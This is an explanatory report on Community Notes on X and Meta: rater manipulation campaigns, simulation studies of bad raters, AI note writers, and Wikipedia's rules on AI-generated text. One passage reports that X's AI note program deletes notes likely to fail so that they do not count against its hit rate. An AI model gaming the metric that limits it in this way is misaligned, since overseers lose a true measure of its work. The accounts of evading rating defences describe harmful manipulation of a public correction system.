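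Notes in less common languages can go unpublished because too few people rate them. Andreou and Sirivianos studied a collection of 2.3 million notes, of which only 1,921 were in Greek script. The Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X had published 7.76% of the Greek notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised that figure to 11.68%, close to the overall rate, which suggests that the Greek notes mostly lacked raters. The researchers recommend recruiting more raters in such languages rather than lowering the threshold for publication, because small communities are the easiest for a coordinated group to take over.

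### Other platforms

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have copied the idea, and Meta has gone furthest. It announced its version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025 and has ended its US fact-checking programme with outside organisations. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, a note must link to a source, and people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that it is helpful. A contributor's ratings begin to count only after they have made ten. Meta also asks contributors whether a note should appear on identical or nearly identical posts, so one judgement can cover many copies.

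A post's author can request another review by different contributors, but the note stays up in the meantime. A note doesn't reduce how widely Meta distributes the post, so any effect depends on what readers do after seeing it. Meta has fully launched the system only in the United States. The company is testing it in 16 Latin American countries and will keep its fact-checkers there until it is confident that notes work well.

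Outsiders can learn less about Meta's version than about X's. Meta lets people see its published notes but says it is still working out how best to share information about the system's performance.

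## How well does Community Notes resist organised manipulation?

A group can't make a note appear just by outnumbering its opponents, because the bridging algorithm depends on agreement between the two sides. Keeping a note hidden may be easier, since that only requires enough people to withhold their agreement.

There is little public evidence of real campaigns. In the clearest case, described in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" in a phone call as a code word for methamphetamine. A note disputing this earned helpful status and appeared publicly in about three hours. The account then asked the 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. CJR found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another, The General, made similar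 requests.

These requests show that people tried to remove notes, but not that they succeeded. Only contributors can rate notes, and CJR doesn't report how many subscribers were contributors. Notes also disappear without a campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that once a note appears, raters who share its viewpoint become more favourable and raters who oppose it become less so. This split is much stronger for notes that later disappear. A campaign could produce that pattern, but so could the larger and more divided audience that a note reaches once it is public. But groups may coordinate in private, so the small number of documented cases doesn't mean that campaigns are rare.

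### A simulation with known bad raters

X's data show how people rated a note, but not whether the note was good or the raters were honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore simulated notes and raters whose qualities they set themselves. The simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed roughly as they are on X. Each rating depended on the note's helpfulness, how well its political leaning matched the rater's, the rater's leniency, and chance. The researchers adjusted the model until the mix of ratings matched X's, about 60% "helpful" and 37% "not helpful". They then ran X's published scoring code on the simulated ratings and compared the notes it selected with the notes that deserved to appear.

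A "bad rater" in this study deliberately rates down notes that are good enough to appear, but rates all other notes honestly. Bad raters opposed every good note in some simulations and only those with one political leaning in others.

When bad raters consistently opposed every good note, they blocked all good notes once they made up about 12% of all raters. When they targeted notes of one political leaning, they had to make up about 20% to block all the good notes on that side, and notes on the other side were unaffected. Those figures are for raters who were not politically polarised. The system was generally easier to disrupt when raters were polarised or mainly rated one side's notes. Depending on the combination, bad raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to block 90% of the targeted notes.

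X filters out raters who disagree with the results too often. This worked well against bad raters who opposed every good note, until they made up about 12% of raters. Beyond that point, they had changed the results that the filter compared them with, so their ratings no longer looked wrong. When bad raters targeted one leaning, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

### Blocking good notes and publishing bad ones

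Blocking a good note leaves a misleading post uncorrected (a false negative), while showing a bad note can wrongly label an accurate post as misleading (a false positive). False positives are easier to notice, because everyone on X can see the note and contributors can rate it down. Only contributors can see a blocked note, so most readers never learn that someone wrote a correction.

Truong and colleagues measured a "suppression rate", the share of good notes that stay hidden, and a "pollution rate", the share of published notes that are not good enough. Both reached 100% in the worst simulations, but the pollution rate can rise without any more poor notes appearing. Suppose that 200 good notes and 20 poor ones would normally appear. If bad raters block all the good notes, the pollution rate rises from 9% to 100%, even though readers see the same 20 poor notes. Similarly, in the simulation,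 the share of poor notes that appeared hardly changed, while X's code went from publishing about 20% of the notes on the targeted side to about 1%.

The simulation therefore tested how well a minority can block good notes, but its bad raters never tried to promote poor ones. *Gaming Consensus*, by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) from Stanford University and X, examines that second danger. It reports that up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes could have been pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, and that X has deployed mitigations.

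Good notes can also fail without any manipulation. Even with no bad raters and no polarisation, 30–40% of the good notes in the simulation stayed hidden. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a real example from June 2026. Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts that made a false claim about the vote and had a combined 25 million views or so. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, but none of the 60 earned helpful status. The accurate notes had plenty of ratings, but nearly all appeared to be stuck because raters disagreed. Someone who saw only the result could not easily tell this deadlock from a successful manipulation campaign.

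### What X adds to the core algorithm

The simulation covered the core algorithm and the filter for unreliable raters. X's live system has other defences, including a search for groups of contributors who rate alike and a model that predicts which notes will soon lose helpful status.

A note that qualifies for helpful status must wait at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in, according to X's documentation from March 2025. If a model predicts that the note will lose its status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes. The model's inputs include whether ratings arrived in bursts and how people rated other notes on the same post. X tuned the model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that end up keeping their status.

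In May 2025 X extended its search for coordination to cover links between a note's writer and its raters. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports that when the system finds "anomalous correlations in ratings", it stops those ratings from helping a note reach helpful status. According to Social Media Today, the system treats the coordinated ratings as if they came from one user.

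These defences seem better at keeping bad notes from appearing than at stopping people from blocking good ones. Social Media Today interprets the May 2025 change as also covering coordinated downvotes, but in its statement X mentions only ratings that help a note appear. The waiting period gives honest contributors and hostile groups alike more time to rate a note. Detecting coordination can also produce false positives, because people who share an opinion may rate the same notes in the same way without any contact.

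The simulation shows that the core algorithm and its filter cannot stop a large enough minority from blocking good notes. It doesn't show that 5% of X's raters could do this today, because the live system might detect them. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that outsiders can't settle the question by running X's code, because they cannot fully reproduce the live system's timing, its rules for locking a note's status or any undocumented rules.

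It is also hard to say how many people "5% of raters" would be in practice. X's June 2025 data include about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 people, far more than most campaigns could recruit. But *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* found that 20% of raters cast 80% of the ratings, so a smaller number of very active people could have the same influence. The simulated bad raters also had an unrealistic advantage, because they always knew which notes were good enough to appear.

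### Pressure on raters in the minority

Since September 2022, a contributor's right to write notes has depended partly on how often their ratings agree with the final results. This rule makes it harder for careless or hostile people to gain influence, but honest people who often disagree with the results lose influence too. They therefore have a reason to rate notes according to the result they expect.

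Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs of this by recalculating raters' positions on the viewpoint line for each week from June 2022 to May 2023. After the rule change, the share of raters on the smaller side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there were closer to the middle on average. New contributors could have caused this shift, so the researchers also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. The correlation between these people's ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial topics also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

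This evidence fits the idea that minority raters drifted towards the majority to protect their standing, but doesn't prove it. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, within weeks of the rule change, and the company relaxed its standard for helpful status around the same time. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that people had started to judge notes more fairly. The move away from controversial topics is more worrying, because the algorithm most needs ratings from both sides on those topics. If minority raters do rate for the expected winner, the algorithm will count their guesses as real agreement between the two sides.

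### Giving more weight to better raters

Once the standard model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint, it gives every rater the same influence on a note's score. Goyal and colleagues change this by adding one number for each rater to the scoring formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

The new number, ρ_u, measures how closely a rater's past ratings follow note quality. A value of 1 gives the standard model, and a value of 0 means that quality has no effect on their ratings.

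Suppose that eight raters of average leniency judge a note, that μ is 0.4, and that their viewpoints don't explain their disagreement. Six rate the note 1 and two rate it 0. Subtracting μ leaves 0.6 for each of the six and −0.4 for each of the two. If we ignore the penalty terms, the standard model's score is the average of these adjusted ratings, 0.35, which is below the threshold of 0.40. Now suppose that ρ_u is 1.1 for the six and 0.5 for the two, whose past ratings had little to do with quality. The new score is the sum of each adjusted rating times its rater's ρ_u, divided by the sum of the squares of ρ_u. This is about 0.46, so the note appears.

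On 45 million real ratings, most weights stayed close to 1, so the typical rater had almost the same influence as before. The lowest-weighted 1% had less than half their previous influence. The differences between raters were fairly stable among people with at least 500 ratings. For them, estimates from two random halves of their ratings had a correlation of 0.89. Among all raters with at least 20 ratings, the correlation was only 0.41, so the estimates are much less reliable for occasional contributors.

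Goyal and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation by adding simulated groups that tried to push down highly rated notes from the other side. With the new method, the targeted notes' scores moved 8–39% less than under the standard model, with the smallest benefit against the smallest groups. In the largest test, the simulated group made up fewer than 2% of raters, yet it typically moved the targeted notes' scores by more than half a standard deviation under the standard model. The new method reduced that movement by only 31%. A campaign aimed at particular notes may therefore do damage with a far smaller share of raters than the 5–20% in Truong and colleagues' simulation.

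In a separate test with artificial notes of known quality, the new method's error was 13% lower than the standard model's when a tenth of raters were bad, and 26% lower when three in ten were. This result and the 26–40% reduction in the ratings needed make the method promising. But many of the bad raters in these tests rated at random, always gave the same answer or followed their politics, and the method detects this kind of behaviour most easily. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it.

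Alimohammadi and colleagues propose instead giving more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts accurately, whether or not they agree with the majority. This reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. Goyal and colleagues object that strict partisans are very predictable, and found that weighting raters in a similar way gave the most influence to people at the political extremes. This is a serious problem for a system meant to find agreement between opponents.

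Goyal and colleagues' method could still put pressure on people in the minority. They argue that it won't penalise political disagreement, because the model attributes it to viewpoint. An expert who spots an error that others missed should also avoid a penalty, as long as the other raters eventually agree. But if the model places viewpoints on a single line, a disagreement over whether to trust a health agency could look like a failure to recognise quality. Adding the second line that Andreou and Sirivianos found might reduce this problem, and Goyal and colleagues' method still needed about 24–27% fewer ratings when they tested it with two lines.

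### Openness and security

All of this research used X's public code or data. Truong and colleagues chose X because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. A public comment to the Oversight Board makes the similar complaint that nobody outside those two companies can verify how much their contributors take part.

Publishing the code and ratings also helps people who want to manipulate notes, much as a public filter list helps advertisers evade it. X reduces this risk a little by releasing ratings 48 hours late. But secrecy would give only partial protection. Meta's system uses the same kind of core algorithm as X's, so an adversary can learn about it from X's code, while independent researchers can't check how well Meta's other defences work. The Telegram channels that CJR found asked their followers to rate notes down, which didn't require understanding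 the algorithm. Openness therefore seems worth the risk, provided that X fixes the faults that outsiders report.

Manipulation is a greater danger where few people can rate notes freely. The Oversight Board has recommended that Meta initially leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of its notes program, and that it not introduce notes during crises or long conflicts. Governments and armed groups could try to manipulate the ratings there to make propaganda look legitimate, while poor internet access and physical danger keep other people from taking part.

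## What happened when AI began writing Community Notes?

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. An AI note writer is an automated account that proposes notes. It can't rate them, so whether the public sees a note still depends on human ratings. When contributors open a note to rate it, they see a label if an AI wrote it. By June 2026, AI accounts were writing more than half of the notes the public saw.

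A program could draft a note for every post on X and overwhelm the raters. To prevent this, X makes each program's account pass an entry test, limits which posts it can write about, and sets a daily quota. Miller and colleagues describe these rules in detail.

### How an account earns its quota

Anyone can set up an AI note writer using an X account with a verified email address and phone number, as long as the account isn't already a contributor. The account first writes practice notes, which only X's software evaluates. Of the latest 50, at least 95% must have links that work, and at least 98% must pass a check for harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that earned helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the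 5th percentile.

This test doesn't check whether a note is true, and a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note. Of the 65 accounts that started, 32 later submitted notes for rating and only 5 failed the ClaimOpinion quality check. The others either never wrote 50 notes or passed the test but submitted nothing afterward.

X supplies posts to AI writers in four feeds. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, and several users have requested a note on each one. The largest has about 24,400 a day and includes posts that a single user has questioned, for example by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether they are true. New accounts get only the smallest feed. To use the largest, an account must have written at least 100 notes and earned at least 100 more "helpful" than "not helpful" verdicts in the past 90 days, among other conditions.

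Access to the larger feeds matters because requests take time to build up. Half of the posts in the smallest feed are more than ten hours old, and by then many of their readers have already seen them. The typical post in the largest feed is about three hours old.

The daily quota depends on the account's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + unresolved)

If raters find 30 notes helpful and 10 not helpful, and leave 60 unresolved, the hit rate is (30 − 10) / 100, or 20%. The account can then submit the maximum of 500 notes a day. A hit rate of 15% allows 200, and 10% allows 50. An operator can therefore raise the limit considerably by holding back weak drafts. The main version of the calculation leaves out unresolved notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writing about a post that few people see does little to lower the hit rate.

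This is a demanding standard. In June 2026, 10.4% of human writers' notes were rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. An AI account with the same results would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit only five notes a day.

However, the quota applies to each account, and one operator can run several accounts. The largest operator submitted roughly 1,400 notes a day in June 2026.

### X's own AI writer

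That operator is SpaceXAI, X's parent company. Its program, the Community Writer, gets its posts from the same feeds as other AI writers and must follow the same entry and quota rules.

Most of the program's work is filtering out posts and draft notes. In June 2026 it received 682,889 posts from the largest feed. A model that predicts whether a post will get a helpful note discarded 83% of them. Two versions of Grok then researched the remaining posts and drafted notes for 76,787. Other models compared the drafts with notes that raters had recently rejected and, for posts with pictures or video, checked screenshots of the cited pages. The program submitted notes on 8,981 of these posts, and 946 posts got a helpful note.

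Once a note is up for rating, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time and protects the quota, because a deleted note still counts toward the total but isn't subtracted from the hit rate as a "not helpful" note is. In the example above, deleting the ten unhelpful notes before raters reached a verdict would have raised the hit rate from 20% to 30%.

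Miller and colleagues report that in June the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those the public saw, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. By September 2026, the public was seeing 86% more notes each day than just before AI began writing them.

All six authors work for SpaceXAI, so they have an interest in the program looking successful. X's public data make the basic counts easy to check, but the authors' claim that AI notes add to human ones is more doubtful. The 86% rise comes from a before-and-after comparison that starts from a weak period. Indicator (2025), a publication that has tracked the program closely, found that contributors wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

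A rough calculation also suggests that AI notes replaced some human ones. The total number of published notes had grown to 1.86 times its old size. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them in September, everyone else wrote 48%, which is about 0.89 times the old total, a fall of 11%. Human notes would have fallen further, because "everyone else" includes other AI writers. Even so, readers were seeing many more corrections than before.

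### Are AI notes better than human ones?

Li and Bakker, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), they compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. About half of the posts had both kinds of note.

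X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, and the human notes 51. Because the bridging algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, a late note can stay hidden even if its raters like it.

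The researchers therefore compared individual ratings on X's scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"). In one version of their analysis, politically neutral and left-leaning raters each scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Because the algorithm requires support from both sides, this pattern helps AI notes less than a gain on both sides would.

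The researchers also recalculated the notes' scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes, but both averages were far below the 0.40 needed for publication. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. The AI note writer used GPT-5-mini and Grok-4-fast, two small models from 2025, so a current system might do better.

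The advantage looks much larger in R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by AI accounts. R Street, a US think tank that opposes European-style regulation of online content, uses these results to support that position. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction.

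| Study | Notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people, same set of posts | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| R Street | All AI and human notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All AI and human notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The last two rows compare notes on different posts. AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned, and their operators try to predict which ones raters will agree about. AI accounts also can't write notes defending a post, while R Street found that 17.6% of human notes did this. X never shows those notes to the public, so leaving them out would raise the human figure from 8.9% to at most about 11%.

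Much of the remaining gap may come from the choice of posts. Choosing posts well saves raters from judging notes that have no chance of being published, but it doesn't show that an AI would write a better note than a person about the same difficult claim. R Street found that AI notes on political subjects were published more often than human notes, at 15.8% compared with 5.7%, but an AI writer could still be picking the least divisive political posts.

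Li and Bakker found, as did R Street, that raters credited AI notes with better sources and less opinion. Both also found that AI writers often correct things that don't need correcting. In R Street's data, raters marked the note as not needed in 50.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

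Neither study independently checked whether the notes were true. When raters criticised a note in Li and Bakker's experiment, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. AI writers have made factual mistakes, including a proposed note from 2025, found by CJR, which claimed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters kept that note from the public.

### Notes that people and AI write together

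In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes. When a contributor with a good record flags a post, the AI model Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, which Grok may use in a new version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions written by early May, which covered 10,600 posts.

The suggestions generally improved the notes. Final versions scored higher on average than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more, though scores often rose and fell between versions. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. About 5% of suggestions objected to any use of AI for notes.

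Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes earned helpful status. The typical one had five raters across all its versions, about half as many as a note usually needs. X treats each revision as a new note, so it has to collect ratings from the start, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward.

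Collaborative notes may still be worth having, because 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other proposed note. But they have not brought in many new people. About 83% of those who rated them had already earned the right to write their own notes.

### Eight accounts, half the notes

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. Six months earlier, CJR had put the share of eight such accounts at between 5% and 10%. The eight accounts in the May figure may have fewer than eight operators, since SpaceXAI runs several accounts.

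Community Notes has always relied heavily on its most active members. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated with data to June 2026) found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of helpful notes since 2024. But about 40,000 people write notes each month, so the top 1% is still hundreds of people who read different sources and make different mistakes. By contrast, a fault in one AI program can affect thousands of notes at once. R Street also warns that a few large operators could introduce a consistent bias, or leave a gap if they stopped.

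SpaceXAI has a further conflict of interest because it owns the platform, sets the rules for AI writers and runs the largest one. It could make its program less likely to write notes about certain people or subjects, including its own business. The studies here did not test for this. SpaceXAI has published the program's code and prompts, which makes some kinds of interference easier to spot.

X's main defence is that people still decide what appears. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of published AI notes shows that people value them. Miller and colleagues add that among posts with a published note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Many of those posts might otherwise have gone uncorrected, but it is hard to know how many, because the Community Writer often writes first and someone who sees a good note has little reason to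 write another.

Raters can veto bad notes, but if AI writers avoid a subject, people have to write the notes themselves. They were still doing so in June, when 30% of posts with a published note had no AI proposal. The veto also depends on raters noticing mistakes. SpaceXAI trains one of its Grok models on what raters have found helpful, so the model may learn to repeat errors that raters tend to miss.

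AI-written notes can do harm even when raters don't approve them. In October 2025, an AI writer wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but CJR reports that screenshots of it spread and that Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted.

### Are people writing fewer notes?

The number of human notes held fairly steady in the first months after AI began writing notes. R Street counted between 54,000 and 70,000 a month from September 2025 to March 2026. Those figures end before the largest growth in AI notes. AI notes made up 12.7% of proposals in March, and by June the Community Writer alone accounted for 41%.

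The programme had also been losing human writers before AI writers could have had much effect. Indicator found that the number of people writing at least one note a month was 8.4% lower in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier. One possible cause is that users can now ask Grok about a post. Indicator cites research by Renault and colleagues that found a substantial drop in proposed notes after Grok's arrival, but the research did not establish that Grok caused it.

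AI notes could discourage people from writing their own if they make human notes less likely to be published. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether publication encourages people to keep writing by comparing first-time writers whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose notes scored just below it. The two groups' notes should be about equally good, so any difference in whether they wrote again would probably come from publication. Having a first note published raised the chance of writing another by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so there may be no effect.

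It's less clear whether people are rating fewer notes. The same researchers counted about 605,000 people a month who write or rate notes, but they tracked changes over time only for writing.

### Why raters' attention is now the limit

A program can now research and write a note in minutes, but people still have to supply the ten or so ratings it needs. Indicator warned in 2025 that AI accounts would lengthen the queue because they add notes without adding ratings.

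There seem to be plenty of ratings in total, but they are spread unevenly. R Street's data contain 35.5 million ratings over almost seven months, or about 170,000 a day. Giving ten to each of the Community Writer's 1,400 daily notes would take only 14,000. But contributors choose what to rate, and they concentrate on famous people and heated arguments. A note on an obscure post can easily get fewer than ten ratings while thousands of people rate notes on a president's post. The average note in R Street's data has about 80 ratings, while De and colleagues found medians of only 23 for human notes and 12 for AI notes.

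Volunteers appear to spend less time rating per published note when AI writes the notes. R Street divided all the ratings each group's notes received by the number of those notes that were published, and found 304 ratings per published AI note and 908 per published human note. If a rating takes 1.5 minutes, as the think tank assumes, that is 7.6 hours of volunteers' time for each published AI note and 22.7 hours for each human one.

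These figures exaggerate how much time AI saves. Many ratings arrive after a note already has enough to be published, especially on popular posts, so most of those hours weren't needed. Li and Bakker showed that AI notes tend to come late and attract fewer raters, so a note can appear to take less rating time because people overlooked it. Raters also told AI writers 277,282 times that a note wasn't needed, which would have taken about 6,900 hours and offsets some of the savings.

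R Street estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would have been published if contributors had fully rated the 7,040 that lacked ratings. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that reached a verdict. Contributors may have skipped many notes because they saw nothing helpful in them.

The think tank proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records, which would give the largest AI accounts even more of the raters' attention. It also proposes AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than a person's. They could clear much of the queue, but X could then no longer say that only people decide what appears. The scoring method by Goyal and colleagues avoids both drawbacks and needs fewer ratings for the same accuracy.

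### What professional fact-checkers think

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers between May and September 2025, mostly before AI notes began to appear. Many already used AI, for example to transcribe recordings and find earlier fact-checks, and thought it could help draft notes quickly. They worried that it would invent sources, state mistakes confidently and misread claims whose meaning depends on local politics or culture. Many wanted a person to make the final decision. X's system leaves that decision to human raters, but they don't need any expertise in the subject.

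The fact-checkers favoured dividing the work. Bozkurt and colleagues used the interviews to build a model in which AI sorts the claims, volunteers deal with simple ones such as an old photograph presented as new, and professionals investigate those that are complex or could do serious harm. Professionals would then work on the contested subjects where Community Notes is weakest because raters seldom agree. An article in Tech Policy Press describes a related proposal from a European fact-checkers' network to have professionals verify notes. Either plan would add the check on accuracy that the entry test lacks, but someone would have to pay for it, and a professional fact-check can take days. The fact-checkers also have a stake in the outcome, since Meta replaced their US colleagues with a notes programme.

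AI writers already depend on the work of professional fact-checkers. Li and Bakker's program cited the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% of human notes, and R Street found that the AI writers often cited AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. If platforms stop paying for fact-checking and these organisations shrink, AI writers will have fewer investigations to cite.

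## How have volunteers dealt with AI-generated content?

Contributors to Community Notes see a label when an AI wrote the note they are rating, but Wikipedia's volunteers usually have to notice AI-generated text themselves before they can check it. The text comes from ordinary accounts, often with tidy footnotes. Since 2023, editors of the English Wikipedia have changed their rules several times, gradually shifting the work of checking from the people who find AI text to the people who want to keep it.

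### Finding the text

In December 2023, several editors talking on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed odd articles that shared phrases such as "stands as a testament". This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview that Lebleu, one of those editors, gave to IEEE Spectrum. The group reproduced the style with ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers find and repair AI-generated text.

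*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* describes how Wikipedia volunteers handle suspected AI-generated text. A volunteer searches Wikipedia for several telltale phrases at once, then looks through the page's history for the edit that added them. Volunteers find "startlingly often" that the edit dates from before 2023, in which case a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it. If the edit is newer, the volunteer checks whether each source exists and supports the text, and removes whatever fails. When a whole article is bad, the volunteer can rewrite it, cut it down to a few reliable sentences or propose deleting it.

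Checking the sources takes most of the time. Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit and brings in about 19% of the English Wikipedia's new active editors, found this when it examined its participants' work. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

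They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds had plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. This problem is harder to detect, and in most of the flagged articles it affected nearly every cited sentence.

A quick search can expose an invented source, but a reviewer has to obtain and read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the sentence citing it. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives the example of an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The AI-written passages cited real German and French publications, but volunteers needed some knowledge of French and zoology to see that the French one was about a different organism.

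Wiki Education's staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the participants had spent creating them. The staff reviewed only flagged articles, so the study can't show how much worse these were than articles newcomers wrote themselves, some of which would also have failed. But two-thirds is a high failure rate for an encyclopedia that depends on its sources.

### Deleting pages without a discussion

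Deleting a Wikipedia article usually requires a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. By 2025 this was too slow for some volunteers who review new pages. One complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

In August 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a rule, G15, that lets an administrator immediately delete a page if a large language model (LLM) wrote it and no person reviewed it. The administrator needs evidence that is quick to check. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", citations of papers that don't exist, and sources on unrelated subjects, such as beetle research in an article about computer science. These show that nobody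 read the page carefully before posting it, because a careful reader would have removed them.

G15 replaced a week of discussion with one administrator's decision, but only for the most carelessly made pages. An article can easily avoid deletion under the rule if its sources exist but don't support its claims. Administrators also can't use G15 to delete a page just because it sounds like a chatbot wrote it or because a detector gave it a high score. Volunteers still had to check those articles sentence by sentence.

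### Banning AI-written text

On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a guideline that LLMs should not be used to generate new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025). It didn't cover AI text added to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to Adair.

Meanwhile, administrators were receiving more and more reports about LLMs, and editors were "being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March 2026, editors accepted Lebleu's proposal to ban using LLMs to generate or rewrite article text. *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, a blog post by the consultancy Beutler Ink, reports a vote of 40 to 2, which fits Adair's count of more than 40 participants. The post notes that TomWikiAssist, the suspected bot that had written articles earlier that month, was not the reason for the ban.

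Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions to the ban. Editors may use an LLM to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate whole articles. AI translation has caused problems, however. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors investigated a group called OKA, which relied mostly on low-paid contractors and told them to paste articles into popular chatbots.

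Before the ban, a reviewer who wanted to remove AI text had to show what was wrong with it. Now the reviewer only has to show that an LLM wrote it, which can save hours of reading sources. But this is often difficult to prove, and people who intend to break the rule won't disclose that they used an LLM.

A ban probably works best on people who don't know that AI text is a problem. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education told its participants not to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, ran their edits through the AI-text detector Pangram almost as soon as they made them, and emailed people whose text it flagged. Only 22% of the 1,406 alerts concerned live articles, and most concerned practice pages, so staff could step in before readers saw the text. About 5% of participants added flagged text to live articles, compared with the 25% the organisation had expected from the earlier trend.

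That comparison uses a projection rather than a similar group who received no warnings, so the true effect may be smaller. Some participants may also have learned to disguise their text. Wiki Education had paid staff and free use of Pangram, which most Wikipedia volunteers don't have.

### Making the restorer check

Suppose that editors discover an account that added AI text to 150 articles over six months. Even with the ban, someone would have to decide which of the 150 additions to remove. By June 2026, the English Wikipedia had a guideline for such cases. Wikipedia's presumptive removal guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, allows editors to revert a series of one person's edits without reviewing each one, under these conditions:

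- The person is blocked for using AI, is inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors must agree on a public noticeboard that removal is appropriate.
- If the person is blocked, they have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and nobody is still discussing the block.
- The edits match the timing and pattern of other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

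To meet the last condition, volunteers have to work out when the person began using AI. Whoever removes the text should link to a discussion that justifies the removal, and invite other editors to take responsibility for the text and restore it.

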